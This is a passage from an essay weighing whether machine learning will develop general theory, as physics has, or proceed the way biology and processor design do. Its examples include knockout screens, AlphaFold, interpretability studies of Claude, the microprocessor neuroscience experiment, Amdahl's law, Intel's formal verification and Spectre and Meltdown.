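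The limit of infinite depth is less settled than that of infinite width. It also gives two different results, depending on the scaling, and it is not yet clear which matters more. A network with infinite width and a finite dataset can fit every example perfectly, so theorists cannot use it to study how performance improves with size. To explain that improvement, they have to let the data and the network grow together.

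### What trained networks have in common

Some regularities appear only when training is finished. By the end of training, the last internal layer of a network that sorts pictures into classes produces nearly the same list of numbers for every picture in a class, and the average lists for the classes are equally far apart. With three classes, the averages form an equilateral triangle, and with four, a regular tetrahedron. Theorists later derived this arrangement from a common type of loss combined with a small penalty on large weights.

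Networks of different designs can also reach nearly the same result. Researchers found that convolutional networks and transformers perform similarly at vision when they have the same computation, data and training recipe, after a long debate about which was better. Diffusion models produce images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. More strangely, when researchers gave the same noise to diffusion models with different architectures, the models produced almost identical images.

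The boldest claim is that different networks form similar representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes internally for each input. Researchers can compare two networks by checking whether both place the same items close together, for example whether both put a photograph of a wolf nearer to one of a dog than to one of a lorry. Studies have found similar representations in networks that differed in their random starting weights, width, architecture or task. Simon and colleagues also describe work by Huh and others, who compared language models with vision models. The better a language model was at its own task, the more its representations resembled those of the vision models, even though it had learned from text and they had learned from images.

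If this holds up, theorists could probably apply an explanation of one network to many others. But Simon and colleagues cite 2026 research by Gröger and others, who found that the apparent convergence depends crucially on how one measures similarity. The range of networks that converge is also uncertain. Even if the convergence is real, networks may be alike because training works the same way everywhere, or because their developers use similar data and copy each other's recipes. Simon and colleagues lean towards the data as the ultimate source, in which case a theory of training alone would not explain the similarity.

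### Objections and replies

Sceptics say that decades of searching would have produced a theory of neural networks by now if one existed. Simon and colleagues answer that neural networks became successful only recently, that large models have revealed regularities nobody could have seen before, and that the field has attracted many more people, including physicists and neuroscientists. Major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop.

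The history supports part of this reply. A blog post, *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, describes the approach that failed. Around 2016, most theorists were trying to prove worst-case guarantees by showing that a network could represent only fairly simple functions. Then Zhang and others, including Recht, trained networks on the usual images but with random labels. One network learned the assigned labels for 95.2% of its training images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, even though the labels were unrelated to the images. When trained with the correct labels, the same kind of network did well on new images. A restriction to simple functions could not explain this success, since the network was evidently able to memorise random labels.

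So the failure was mainly in worst-case guarantees, and learning mechanics is a different undertaking. That removes a reason for pessimism but gives little reason for confidence. More people and more time will help only if there is a general theory to find. In the comments, the post's author compares the field with research on the Sun. Physicists already knew before the Second World War what the Sun consisted of and how it produced energy. Learning theorists have measured regularities and worked out some limiting cases, but they have only a rudimentary account of how training produces capable systems. The author became slightly more positive after reading more of the work that Simon and colleagues cite.

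A related worry is that the networks that theorists can solve are primitive compared with a large language model. The reply is that although explaining a whole language model will take considerable time, "local theories" of particular parts are already useful. Examples include rules for scaling hyperparameters, some newer update rules, and methods for tracing a model's output to the training examples that influenced it.

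*Quick Paper Review* is skeptical, reporting that, judging by conversations with engineers, academic theories of this kind have not been useful in practice for large language models. It makes an exception for the transfer of hyperparameters from small models to large ones, but points out that people could have found those rules by experiment or with a simple toy model. The point about toy models partly supports the case for theory. If a toy network is enough to derive a rule that works in large models, toy networks are not too primitive to be useful, even if much of the more elaborate mathematics is unnecessary.

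But the reply defends the usefulness of theory, and a collection of local theories is not yet a general theory. Deep linear networks learn non-linearly but can represent only linear functions, while lazy networks can represent non-linear functions but learn in an essentially linear way. Real networks are non-linear in both respects. Theorists can solve some special cases that are also non-linear in both, but Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no common framework connects these cases.

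Other critics say that a model's high-level behaviour, such as its abilities and goals, is what matters, and that a theory of parameters and slopes is too detailed to capture it. Simon and colleagues agree that high-level behaviour is important, but say that people should study these systems at several levels, with learning mechanics as the physics, interpretability research as the biology and the study of behaviour as the psychology. In the Imbue interview, Simon says that it would be hard to explain thought from quantum physics alone, but that explaining why neurons fire requires atomic physics.

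This reply mostly divides the labour rather than rebutting the objection, and it concedes a lot. According to *Quick Paper Review*, learning mechanics cannot reveal the algorithm inside any particular network or serve as a rigorous tool for auditing one. A hospital that wanted to know how a model reached a diagnosis would need other methods. Simon and colleagues similarly describe their theory as too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. They hope it will put interpretability on firmer ground, for instance by showing when a feature really does correspond to a direction in a network's internal space. That would be valuable, but it is still mostly a hope.

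The remaining objection, and the hardest to answer, is that the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of learning. The experiment with random labels lends it some support, since the networks and the training method stayed the same and whether there was anything to learn depended only on the labels. One commenter on *Quick Paper Review* argued that sophisticated theories of training have been so hard to connect to the largest models because the important complexity is in the data. The reviewer replied that the learner matters too, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data.

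Simon and colleagues say that both kinds of theory are necessary and that learning mechanics includes both. This is reasonable, but the theory of data is less developed. That matters because the equation for the linear network can predict which pattern the network will learn first only after someone has measured the strength, s, of each pattern. For ordinary text, nobody yet knows what to measure in place of s.

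*Thoughts on learning mechanics*, which is otherwise sympathetic, reports no satisfying theory of data either. The closest candidate it mentions is the single-index model, in which the right answer depends on one weighted sum of the inputs. House prices would fit this model if they depended only on a single score that combined size, age, location and other features. Theorists can calculate how hard it is for a network to learn such a score, but human language is unlikely to be that simple.

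Simon and colleagues list ten open questions that they expect a theory to settle within the next decade. One is how to predict the exponents in scaling laws, which set how quickly the loss falls as a model or its dataset grows. Researchers can measure these exponents, but nobody can reliably calculate them beforehand for realistic systems. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* explains that a correct prediction would be convincing because each exponent depends on the data, the architecture and the training method, so a theorist who left out anything important would probably get it wrong.

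## The view that the field will resemble molecular and cell biology

Simon and colleagues leave it to interpretability research to explain how a particular model arrives at an answer. A third view is that most knowledge of learned systems will consist of such explanations. On this view, researchers will find many mechanisms, one at a time and by experiment, but few general laws. Molecular and cell biologists have worked this way for decades, so their experience gives some idea of what to expect.

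### Knockouts, screens and directed evolution

In a gene knockout, biologists disable one gene and see what changes. Suppose they suspect that a certain gene helps cells repair their DNA. They make a short piece of RNA that matches part of the gene and put it into cells together with Cas9, a protein that cuts DNA where the RNA fits. The cells mend the cut, often with a mistake that disables the gene. The biologists read the DNA to confirm the damage, expose altered and unaltered cells to radiation, and count the survivors. If fewer of the altered cells survive, the biologists put a working copy of the gene back into the altered cells and repeat the test. If this restores their resistance to radiation, the lower survival was probably caused by the missing gene rather than by some accident of the procedure.

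The biologists need the gene's sequence, a reason to suspect that gene and a way to measure repair for this experiment, but they do not need a theory of the cell. An ablation in machine learning is nearly the same experiment and has the same weakness, since a part can matter even if removing it changes nothing. Kelley and Scott (2008), in *The evolution of biology*, an essay in EMBO Reports, note that many knockouts have no visible effect. Other genes may make up for the missing one, or the effect may appear only in certain conditions.

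Researchers can run a large screen without suspecting a particular gene. The *Nature* editorial *The human genome at ten* (2010) describes one in which researchers disabled each of the 21,000 protein-coding genes in human cells and used a microscope to record how the cells behaved. They needed a list of the genes, a molecule to silence each one, and a measurement that a machine could repeat thousands of times. *Perspective: Dimensions of the scientific method* (2019) explains that researchers now ask which of thousands of genes respond to some change, rather than whether gene X does.

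Testing so many genes at once produces false alarms. Suppose that 200 of the 21,000 genes matter for cell division, that the test detects 90% of them, and that it wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag 180 genes correctly and 208 by mistake. Testing the flagged genes again would leave about 162 correct ones and 2 mistakes, if the errors are random. But a silencing molecule that also hits a second gene will cause the same error every time, so biologists repeat the test with a different molecule for the same gene.

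Directed evolution goes further, because biologists use it to make something useful without knowing how it works. To make an enzyme that removes stains in hot water, for example, they start with one that works a little, copy its gene with a method that introduces random errors, and put the copies into bacteria, which produce thousands of slightly different enzymes. They test these in hot water, keep the best, and repeat the procedure with those. Frances Arnold, a chemical engineer, received a share of the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

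Here the biologists need a starting enzyme and a reliable test, but they don't need to know the enzyme's shape or why a change helps. An enzyme with 300 amino acids has 5,700 variants with a single change, since each position can hold any of 19 other amino acids, and about 16 million with two. A laboratory can often test most of the single changes but rarely all the pairs, so it may get stuck if two changes help only together.

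Training a network is a similar search, but it is far more efficient because it uses the gradient of the loss. The biologists have no gradient and learn only which variants scored best. Researchers who compare whole architectures by their benchmark scores are in much the same position.

### Protein structure without a law of folding

Lawrence Kelley works on protein structure at Imperial College London, and Michael Scott is a philosopher at the University of Manchester. They wrote their essay against the idea, which comes mostly from physics, that good science consists of finding simple and general explanations. They argue that accounts of scientific method centred on general theory misdescribe what biologists do. Biologists who took such accounts seriously would have to dismiss much of their own research as unscientific, and the research that remained would solve fewer problems.

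Their main example is the shape of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and its shape largely determines what it does. In 2008, biologists knew more than seven million protein sequences but only about 50,000 shapes, because finding a shape in the laboratory was slow and expensive. They understood the forces involved reasonably well, but a typical protein could in theory take between 10¹⁰⁰ and 10⁵⁰⁰ shapes. A computer that checked a trillion shapes every second would need 10⁸⁸ seconds to check even the smaller number, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. More sophisticated simulations had not solved the problem either, and after more than 20 years nobody had found a straightforward rule for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence.

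The methods that worked relied on data. One program searched databases for proteins with related sequences, a neural network processed the results, and further programs used statistics from known structures to propose shapes. None of these steps had to resemble how a real protein folds, so a wrong prediction was evidence of a flaw in the software rather than in any theory of folding.

AlphaFold, which also learned from measured structures, later did much better, predicting many protein shapes about as accurately as laboratories can measure them. Nobody has derived a law of folding that could replace it. This is probably the best example of a hard scientific problem that people solved with data after attempts to solve it from theory had failed.

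AlphaFold relies on theory more than it appears to, though. Searching for related sequences is useful because related proteins descend from a common ancestor and usually keep much the same shape. AlphaFold also uses the fact that positions in a protein that tend to change together during evolution often touch in the folded shape. Nobody can calculate a protein's shape from the theory of evolution, but people used the theory to see which data would be informative. Kelley and Scott themselves accept evolution as biology's one simple high-level generalisation. It also unifies the subject because common descent is why biologists can learn about human genes from mice and yeast.

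Evolution is also why they expect little other general theory. It keeps random changes that help or do little harm, and it does not favour mechanisms that people find simple. Biologists had to give up the rule "one gene, one protein, one function" when they found that a cell can make several proteins from one gene, and that some proteins do different jobs in different parts of the cell.

This argument also applies to learned systems, because training keeps whatever reduces the loss, whether or not a person could understand it. But the essay covers less of biology than its title suggests. Most of its examples come from bioinformatics, where the aim is often prediction, whereas a biologist who does a knockout usually wants to know what a gene does. The two authors mention that some philosophers think explaining something in biology means describing its mechanisms, each of which follows rules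 that hold only within a narrow range. People who compare machine learning with biology mostly have this kind of explanation in mind.

### Hypotheses without a general theory

John Platt, a biophysicist at the University of Chicago, asked in *Strong Inference* (1964) why molecular biology and particle physics were moving so much faster than other sciences, and decided that the main reason was their method. Scientists in these fields wrote down several possible explanations, ran an experiment designed to rule out at least one of them, and repeated the process with those that were left. On Platt's account, biologists were doing almost the opposite of simply trying things to see what happens.

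One of his examples concerns DNA. In 1953, James Watson and Francis Crick proposed that the molecule has two strands, which raised the question of whether the strands separate when a cell divides. Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl grew bacteria on a heavy form of nitrogen, moved them to ordinary nitrogen, and measured the density of their DNA after one division. If the strands had stayed together, some of the DNA would have been heavy and some light. Instead, all of it had an intermediate density, as expected if the strands had separated and each had acquired a new partner.

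Such experiments quickly reduce the number of possibilities. If each one rules out half of the remaining explanations, six are enough to choose among 64. At a conference in 1958, the physicist Leo Szilard said that anyone who stopped to think would find only about five ways proteins could be made, not 50, and that a few experiments would distinguish them. A cell biologist objected that no two cells have the same properties. Cyrus Levinthal, a molecular biologist, replied that one should study the simplest system that has the properties of interest.

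Platt does not prove that the method caused the fields' rapid progress. He picked two successful fields and described how some of their leaders worked. The molecular biologists also had new tools and, in DNA, an unusually simple object to study. Kelley and Scott think the discovery of DNA's structure gave people an unfounded hope of further insights just as simple. But Platt's examples show that biologists could have very precise hypotheses without a general theory of the cell.

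A hypothesis in this sense is a claim about a particular case that an experiment could rule out, such as the claim that the two strands of a DNA molecule stay together when it is copied. A field can have thousands of these and still lack a general theory. The claim that biology has little general theory is therefore much weaker than the claim that it has no hypotheses, and much better supported.

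Cancer researchers argued about the stronger description in 2010, when Nature printed two opposing articles. In *Hypotheses first*, Robert Weinberg wrote that projects to sequence whole tumour genomes had brought modest results for their cost. They had found several new cancer genes and a general measure of how unstable tumour genomes are. He asked whether one large project was worth the loss of 20 or 30 small ones that tested hypotheses, and he feared that young scientists would leave if small laboratories could not get funding.

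Todd Golub replied in *Data first*. According to a student's summary in *Out with the old, in with the new* (2010), one of his examples was the leukaemia drug imatinib, whose history began in the 1960s when researchers noticed a genetic abnormality under the microscope. Observation came first, but the chemists who later developed the drug had a definite hypothesis that blocking the abnormal protein would stop the disease.

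Weinberg and Golub disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. Weinberg approved of screens that silence large numbers of genes and called them "remarkably productive". He explained that the people who run such a screen do not know which genes will turn up but have clear hypotheses about what will happen to the cells. Golub wrote that researchers would struggle to separate signal from noise without comprehensive data. A blog post, *hypotheses or data first*, points out that separating them first requires some idea of what counts as a signal.

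Large collections of data can also test hypotheses that came from small experiments. *The value of cancer genomics* (2010), a post on a genomics blog, gives an example from Weinberg's own research on a chain of proteins that makes cells grow. Tumour data showed that mutations in one member of the chain, KRAS, may be present in nearly 90% of pancreatic cancers, while mutations in other members are much less common. The data confirmed that the chain was important and gave biologists a new question, because the laboratory work had not explained this difference.

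Anya Plutynski, in *The Cancer Genome Atlas Project*, examines the largest American project of this type, which covered more than 11,000 samples from 33 cancers by 2016. Its organisers assumed that mutations are major causes of cancer, and that a few "driver" mutations contribute to the disease while the other "passenger" mutations do not. They needed data to tell drivers from passengers, but could not analyse the data without some prior idea of the difference, so they had to revise both as they went along. Their assumptions also affected what they left out of the analysis, such as the structure of the surrounding tissue, which influences how a cancer develops. Plutynski also cites a later estimate that the false positive rate in the original papers may have been as high as 40%.

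Machine learning has the same variety. A team that tries 50 learning rates is running a small screen. The colleague who traced Rahimi's broken training run to a rounding error was testing a specific explanation. Neither needed a general theory, but only the colleague needed a hypothesis about a mechanism.

### Mechanisms inside language models

Interpretability researchers have borrowed biologists' vocabulary and some of their methods. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that their employer, Anthropic, had released about five months earlier.

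Most of the network's individual units respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers could not read the mechanism directly from them. Instead they trained a second, more readable network to imitate the model's internal calculations. This substitute has about 30 million features, according to *Paper of the Day*, a summary of the study. Features are patterns of activity that a person can often recognise as standing for a word or an idea. For a given prompt, the researchers traced which features influenced which others on the way to the output, and drew the result as an "attribution graph". Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method in a companion paper.

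One of their cases concerns rhyme. The model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". A language model produces its output one word at a time, so it could do this in at least two ways. It might produce the line without regard to the ending and find a rhyme only at the last word. Or the last word might be represented inside the network from the start and influence the words before it. The researchers expected the first, but the graph pointed to the second, because features for "rabbit" were active before the model had produced any of the second line.

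They then tested this on the original model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model produced a line ending in "habit". When they activated a feature for "green" at the same point, it produced a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

The graph alone could only suggest a mechanism, because it described a substitute for the model. The changes to the model itself are much better evidence. They are also more informative than an ordinary knockout, which often shows only that something stops working. The researchers put in a word of their choice, and the model produced a well-formed line that led up to it. The experiment is close to what Platt recommended, with two explanations, a test to distinguish them, and a result the researchers had not expected.

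The method has serious limits. The researchers report that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a fraction of the computation. It works best on short prompts, and a person may need a few hours to make sense of one graph. The rhyme result does not show that the model prepares every line this way, or that it does anything similar over several pages. Anthropic's post about the research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, says that the company's developers do not understand how models do most of what they do.

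In a later study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) make a broader claim. They report that Claude has developed something with the same functions as the "global workspace" in the brain, a theory developed by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux. According to this theory, most processing goes on without a person's awareness, but a small part becomes available for many purposes at once, including speech and deliberate reasoning.

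To find it, the researchers used a technique called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. With the lens, they pick out the internal patterns that a model is ready to put into words, which they call the J-space. According to Anthropic's summary, these patterns are smaller in magnitude than others, but the model can use them for many tasks. Once the pattern for "France" is active, for example, the model can use it to find the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, the model could still hold an ordinary conversation but lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions.

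This result is more convincing because the model kept other abilities, such as grammar. If it had lost those too, the researchers would have learned only that they had broken something important. The finding that the model can report what is in the J-space is weaker evidence, because the researchers had selected these patterns for being ready to put into words. The results on reasoning depend less on this selection.

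Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses that the company invited from outside experts, including *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* by Dehaene and Naccache (2026). The blog post *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an openly available model and concludes that the research does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

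If the claim about function holds up, it is broader than a single mechanism but much narrower than a general theory. Biology has many regularities of similar scope. For example, nearly all plant and animal cells keep their DNA in a nucleus. Every biologist can rely on this, though no one could have derived it from chemistry in advance. Researchers would have to look for the workspace in models from many developers to find out whether it is a regularity of this kind.

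### The radio and the microprocessor

Biologists and neuroscientists have also criticised their own methods, and their criticisms apply to interpretability. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Yuri Lazebnik (2002) wrote about his own field, the study of how cells kill themselves. Scientists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on it, and it seemed to him that the more facts they learned, the less they understood. To find out why, he imagined how his colleagues would repair an old radio with about a hundred components.

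The biologists begin by collecting many identical working radios and sorting the parts by colour and shape. Then they remove one part at a time. One researcher finds that the music stops when a certain wire is removed. Because the wire leads to a long metal object, that object becomes famous as the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory finds a graphite object that some radios need instead. The two camps argue until a third researcher discovers the switch that determines which object the radio uses.

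Lazebnik accepts that this approach would sometimes succeed, for example when one part has burned out and the biologists can see the damage and replace it. But they would probably fail if several adjustable parts were badly tuned, because a badly tuned part looks the same and has the same connections as a well-tuned one. An engineer could repair the radio with a circuit diagram, which gives the quantities needed to calculate how the parts behave together. The biologists' diagrams show mostly arrows. Lazebnik wanted biologists to adopt a formal, quantitative language, which is a more modest aim than a general theory of cells. Anthropic's attribution graphs attach numbers to their arrows, but each graph applies to a single prompt.

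Lazebnik's radio was a thought experiment. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) reports a real experiment on a simulation of the MOS 6502. This chip, or a nearly identical version, ran the Apple I and the Atari video game system. It has 3,510 transistors, and engineers understand it completely. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, like an animal's behaviour and analysed the chip with standard methods from neuroscience.

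| What they did | What they found | What they missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Removed each transistor in turn | 1,565 removals had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, and the other 385 stopped one or two | Transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and none of them belongs to a particular game |
| Compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest point on the screen | A small number followed the brightness closely | The five that they examined had no direct role in setting it |
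| Checked whether past activity in one region helped to predict activity in another | Some real connections between parts of the chip | They missed at least one real connection and found one that does not exist |
| Reduced the activity of all the transistors to six signals | Some signals matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | How the chip processes information |

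Most of these findings are true, and many would look impressive in a paper about the brain. If removing a cell made an animal lose one ability, for instance, a neuroscientist might conclude that the cell was responsible for that ability. By the same reasoning, someone could mistakenly conclude that a transistor was responsible for Donkey Kong because removing it stopped only that game from running.

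More data would not have helped much, because Jonas and Kording already had a complete wiring diagram and a simulation that generated about 1.5 gigabytes of information every second. An electrical engineer understands the chip through intermediate concepts, such as a register, which stores a number, and an adder, which adds two of them. None of the methods led to these concepts. The researchers suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. They also write that anyone who had the right hypothesis about the chip's structure could test it fairly easily. This is close to the advice Levinthal and Platt gave in the 1960s and earlier, to choose a simple case and think of possible explanations first.

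They analysed only the start of each game, and they acknowledge that brains differ from processors and that newer methods might do better. They recommend trying methods on systems that people already understand. Interpretability researchers can do this by building small networks with a known mechanism and checking whether their tools find it.

### How far the comparison holds

Networks are much easier to study than cells. A researcher with access to a model can read every parameter, make identical copies, change one number in a copy, and undo the change. Cells differ from each other, and biologists often have to destroy a cell to measure what is inside it. A developer can also train the same network again with different data, so one of Kelley and Scott's reasons for pessimism about biology does not apply to networks. Their reason is that nobody knows enough about the environments in which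 organisms evolved, and nobody can run evolution again.

But researchers had complete access to the simulated microprocessor, and the standard methods still failed to explain it. Complete access does not help researchers decide what to look for, and it does not make every experiment feasible. A set of 30 million features contains about 450 trillion pairs that researchers could switch off together. Many researchers also lack complete access. Anthropic keeps Claude's parameters private, so outsiders can try Anthropic's methods on open models but cannot repeat the experiments on Claude.

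Biologists have one large advantage over researchers who study machine learning models, because the basic machinery of cells hardly changes. In 1987, Melanie Lee and Paul Nurse found a human gene that could replace a missing gene for cell division in yeast, although the ancestors of humans and yeast separated roughly a billion years ago. A biologist who works out such a mechanism can expect the result to remain true for longer than a human lifetime. AI developers, however, replace their models every year or two, and each new model has new parameters. The features behind "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku may have no exact counterpart in a later model, and a developer might abandon the architecture altogether. Even a correct finding may therefore no longer apply to current models by the time people could make much use of it.

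How much this matters depends on what the models have in common and how long it takes to repeat the work. Developers have kept the transformer since 2017, and if networks converge on similar representations, as some of the studies that Simon and colleagues cite suggest, many findings will carry over from one model to the next. People will never keep up with new models if they need several hours for every prompt, but a laboratory can examine each model as it appears if a computer can do most of the analysis.

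Cancer may be a better comparison than healthy cells. Plutynski describes a cancer as a varied population of cells that keeps acquiring mutations, so a published cancer genome is a kind of consensus across that population. Nature reported in 2010 that most cancers had their own genetic characteristics, which made widely applicable treatments hard to find. Yet the same few pathways recur across cancers, and doctors can test a tumour for known mutations before choosing a drug. Interpretability researchers might similarly have to examine every new model, looking first for mechanisms found in earlier ones.

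## How computer design divides the work between theory and measurement

Engineers understand the microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied because people designed it from parts whose functions they chose in advance. Even so, designers probably use theory for only part of their work, relying on proof to show that a machine gives the right answers and on measurement to find out how fast it is.

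### Machines as experiments

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, shared the 1975 Turing Award, the main prize in computer science. In their award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), they argued that every new machine or program is an experiment, because people find out how it behaves by running it.

Newell and Simon's "Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry" argues that building a machine is an unusually informative experiment, because people can open the machine and relate its structure to its behaviour. A few runs and a look at the code are enough to show that a theorem-proving program fails, so nobody has to build 100 copies to show it statistically. People can also inspect the parameters of a learned system, but this rarely reveals the flaw.

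Newell and Simon thought an empirical science could have general theory. They admired what they called laws of qualitative structure, such as the doctrine that all living things consist of cells and the germ theory of disease. Germ theory has many exceptions, but doctors learned from it what kind of cause to look for. Such laws are less precise than the equations that Simon and colleagues hope for in machine learning, and broader than a single mechanism. Newell and Simon also admired the 1930s theory of what computers can and cannot compute.

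Nobody had a comparable theory of how well a computer would perform. Herbert Simon's example was time-sharing, in which one computer serves many people by switching quickly between them. According to a passage in Matuschak's notes on Simon's book *The Sciences of the Artificial*, designers had only fragments of theory, most of their first systems had serious faults, and most predictions of performance were "startlingly inaccurate". The main way to improve these systems was by building them and watching how they behaved. Simon thought some people had wrongly expected a purely mathematical science because computers are abstract, according to University of Colorado course notes on the book.

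### How designers evaluate a processor feature

Designers still measure performance, but they now do much of the measuring before anyone builds the machine. Suppose a team is choosing the size of a cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. The team first collects workloads, which are programs that represent what customers will run. It then runs them on a simulator, which *SIRIS* (2026) defines as an executable model that estimates how a design performs under a specified workload.

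A larger cache holds more data but takes longer to search. The average time for one access is

time to search the cache + share of accesses that miss × time to fetch the data from main memory

In this table of invented numbers, a fetch from main memory takes 100 cycles, a cycle being one tick of the processor's clock.

| Cache size | Time to search it | Accesses that miss | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
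| 32 kilobytes | 4 cycles | 5% | 9 cycles |
| 64 kilobytes | 5 cycles | 3% | 8 cycles |
| 128 kilobytes | 7 cycles | 2% | 9 cycles |

The middle size is best here. The formula is simple arithmetic, but the share of misses depends on the programs people run, so the team has to measure it. The team repeats the measurement for many designs, which engineers call a sweep. Testing every combination of eight sizes, four internal layouts and three rules for discarding old data on 50 workloads takes 4,800 simulations.

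Simulators make it practical to compare many designs, but a detailed simulation is extremely slow. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues (2009) report in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* that a simulation of the whole chip ran at two or three cycles a second, while the finished processor ran at 2.66 billion. At that rate, simulating one second of the processor's operation would take at least 28 years. Designers therefore compare performance on simpler models, which run faster because they omit details, and check the best designs on a prototype.

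Testing a processor design by building it is expensive. According to Kaivola and colleagues, a new Intel processor typically occupied more than 500 engineers for two to three years, then needed another nine to twelve months of work after the first chips arrived. Processor designers, much like Nielsen's clockmaker, therefore have a strong reason to rule out bad designs before building them.

### Two formulas that limit the search

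Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the most that a team can gain by speeding up part of a task. If the part takes up a share p of the original time and becomes s times faster, the whole task becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a task takes 100 seconds and a new circuit speeds up 90% of the work tenfold. Those 90 seconds shrink to 9 and the other 10 don't change, so the task takes 19 seconds, about 5.3 times faster. Speeding up the same part a hundredfold makes the whole task about 9.2 times faster. Even an infinitely fast circuit could not make the task more than 10 times faster, so a team that needs a 20-fold speedup can abandon the plan without simulating anything.

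The roofline model gives a similar limit for a chip that has to fetch its data from memory. The chip's speed cannot exceed the smaller of two numbers:

- its peak rate of calculation
- its memory bandwidth × the number of operations it performs on each byte it fetches

With a bandwidth of 3 trillion bytes a second and 100 operations per byte, the limit is 300 trillion operations a second. If the chip's circuits could do 1,000 trillion, 70% of that capacity would go unused, and adding more circuits would not make the chip faster.

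The model explains why language models commonly serve many users together. If each parameter takes up two bytes, a language model serving one user does roughly one multiplication and one addition for every parameter it fetches, or about one operation per byte. The same chip can then do at most 3 trillion operations a second. If it serves 100 users together, it can use each parameter 100 times per fetch, and the limit rises to 300 trillion.

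Both formulas are general theory, since they apply even to machines that nobody has built yet. But they give only upper limits, and designers have to measure some of the numbers that go into them. A team can use theory to rule out designs that cannot work, then measure the others to find the best one. The hypothesis therefore understates how much theory contributes to designing for performance.

### Proof in place of testing

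In 1994, Thomas Nicely, a mathematician in Virginia, found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. For example, 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 is about 1.33382, but the chip gave 1.33374. The errors occurred because a few entries were missing from a table that the division circuit used. Most users would rarely have encountered the error, but Intel eventually offered replacements and set aside $475 million to cover the cost.

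More testing would have been a poor remedy for the Pentium fault because, as Kaivola and colleagues point out, one instruction with two 80-bit inputs has 2¹⁶⁰ possible input combinations, or more than 10⁴⁸. After the fault, Intel turned to formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets a written specification for every input covered. The company began with the arithmetic circuits of the Pentium Pro and extended the method over several later designs.

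Intel's main technique was symbolic simulation, which feeds a circuit variables instead of the particular ones and zeros used in ordinary simulation. Suppose the specification requires an output of 1 when exactly one of the inputs a and b is 1, and the circuit computes "a or b, but not both". The simulator works out the output as an expression in a and b, and a program checks that this expression always agrees with the specification, without trying the four cases one by one. For multiplication and division, the expressions grow too large, so engineers split the proof into smaller steps.

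For the Core i7, Intel used proof as the main way to check the execution cluster, the part of the processor that carries out calculations. The team dropped coverage-driven testing, in which engineers list interesting situations and run random inputs until they have tried nearly all of them. The cluster had more than 2,700 distinct low-level instructions, and the work took about 20 person-years. Kaivola and colleagues say the team was about the size of a typical testing team, or perhaps slightly larger.

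Three faults in the cluster still reached the manufactured chips, the lowest number for any cluster in the processor. This is good evidence that proof can replace a large amount of testing, but it is not a controlled comparison, and the people who reported it had also done the work. They say their technique suits self-contained calculating circuits better than complicated control logic.

The team missed five faults, including two that tests of the whole chip caught before manufacture. The engineers missed two of the five because they had not finished the relevant proofs in time, and the other three because the specification was wrong. One of those three arose because the design and its specification had both inherited the same outdated material from an earlier project. In another, the cluster correctly followed its rules for communicating with the memory system, but the rules led to the wrong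 result.

Proof also depended on experiment and intuition. The engineers had to make assumptions about the signals that would reach the cluster from outside, so they checked those assumptions during ordinary simulations and found many that needed correcting. They also had to find about 800 conditions that always hold inside the cluster. Kaivola and colleagues call the skill of finding such conditions "something of a black art", which is close to what Rahimi said about training neural networks. In the engineers' work, however, a computer can prove whether a guessed condition always holds.

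### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attack on processors. Both exploit the way a fast processor works ahead. While it waits for data, it predicts which instructions will come next and starts running them. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results, but data it fetched along the way may stay in the cache.

In Meltdown, a program tries to read a byte of protected memory. The processor blocks the read, but an affected chip may already have fetched the byte and started on the next instructions. The attacker writes those instructions to load one of 256 memory locations, depending on the value of the secret byte. The processor discards the results of these instructions but leaves a copy of the loaded data in the cache. The program then times a read of each location, and the fastest one reveals the byte. In Spectre, the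 attacker manipulates the processor's predictions so that another program leaks its own data in a similar way.

A processor's specification usually covers the values that programs should end up with, but not how long each step should take or what may remain in the cache. An affected chip could therefore have met its specification, and a proof against that specification would not have revealed the problem. Performance measurements would not have revealed it either, since they correctly showed that working ahead made programs faster. Researchers had known for years that timing can reveal secrets, but the specification did not forbid such leaks.

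The hypothesis therefore also needs revising where it concerns correctness. Designers rely on proof where they have a precise specification and a circuit their methods can handle. They test the rest, but neither proof nor testing protects people against a harm that nobody has thought to describe.

### A circuit that worked on one chip

Processor designers usually understand a design before they test it. In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex tested circuits before understanding them, in an experiment much like directed evolution. He wanted a circuit that could distinguish a low tone from a high one, and he used a chip whose circuits software can rearrange. He started with random arrangements of 100 of the chip's cells. A computer loaded each arrangement onto the chip, measured how well it separated the tones, and made new arrangements by mixing and altering the best.

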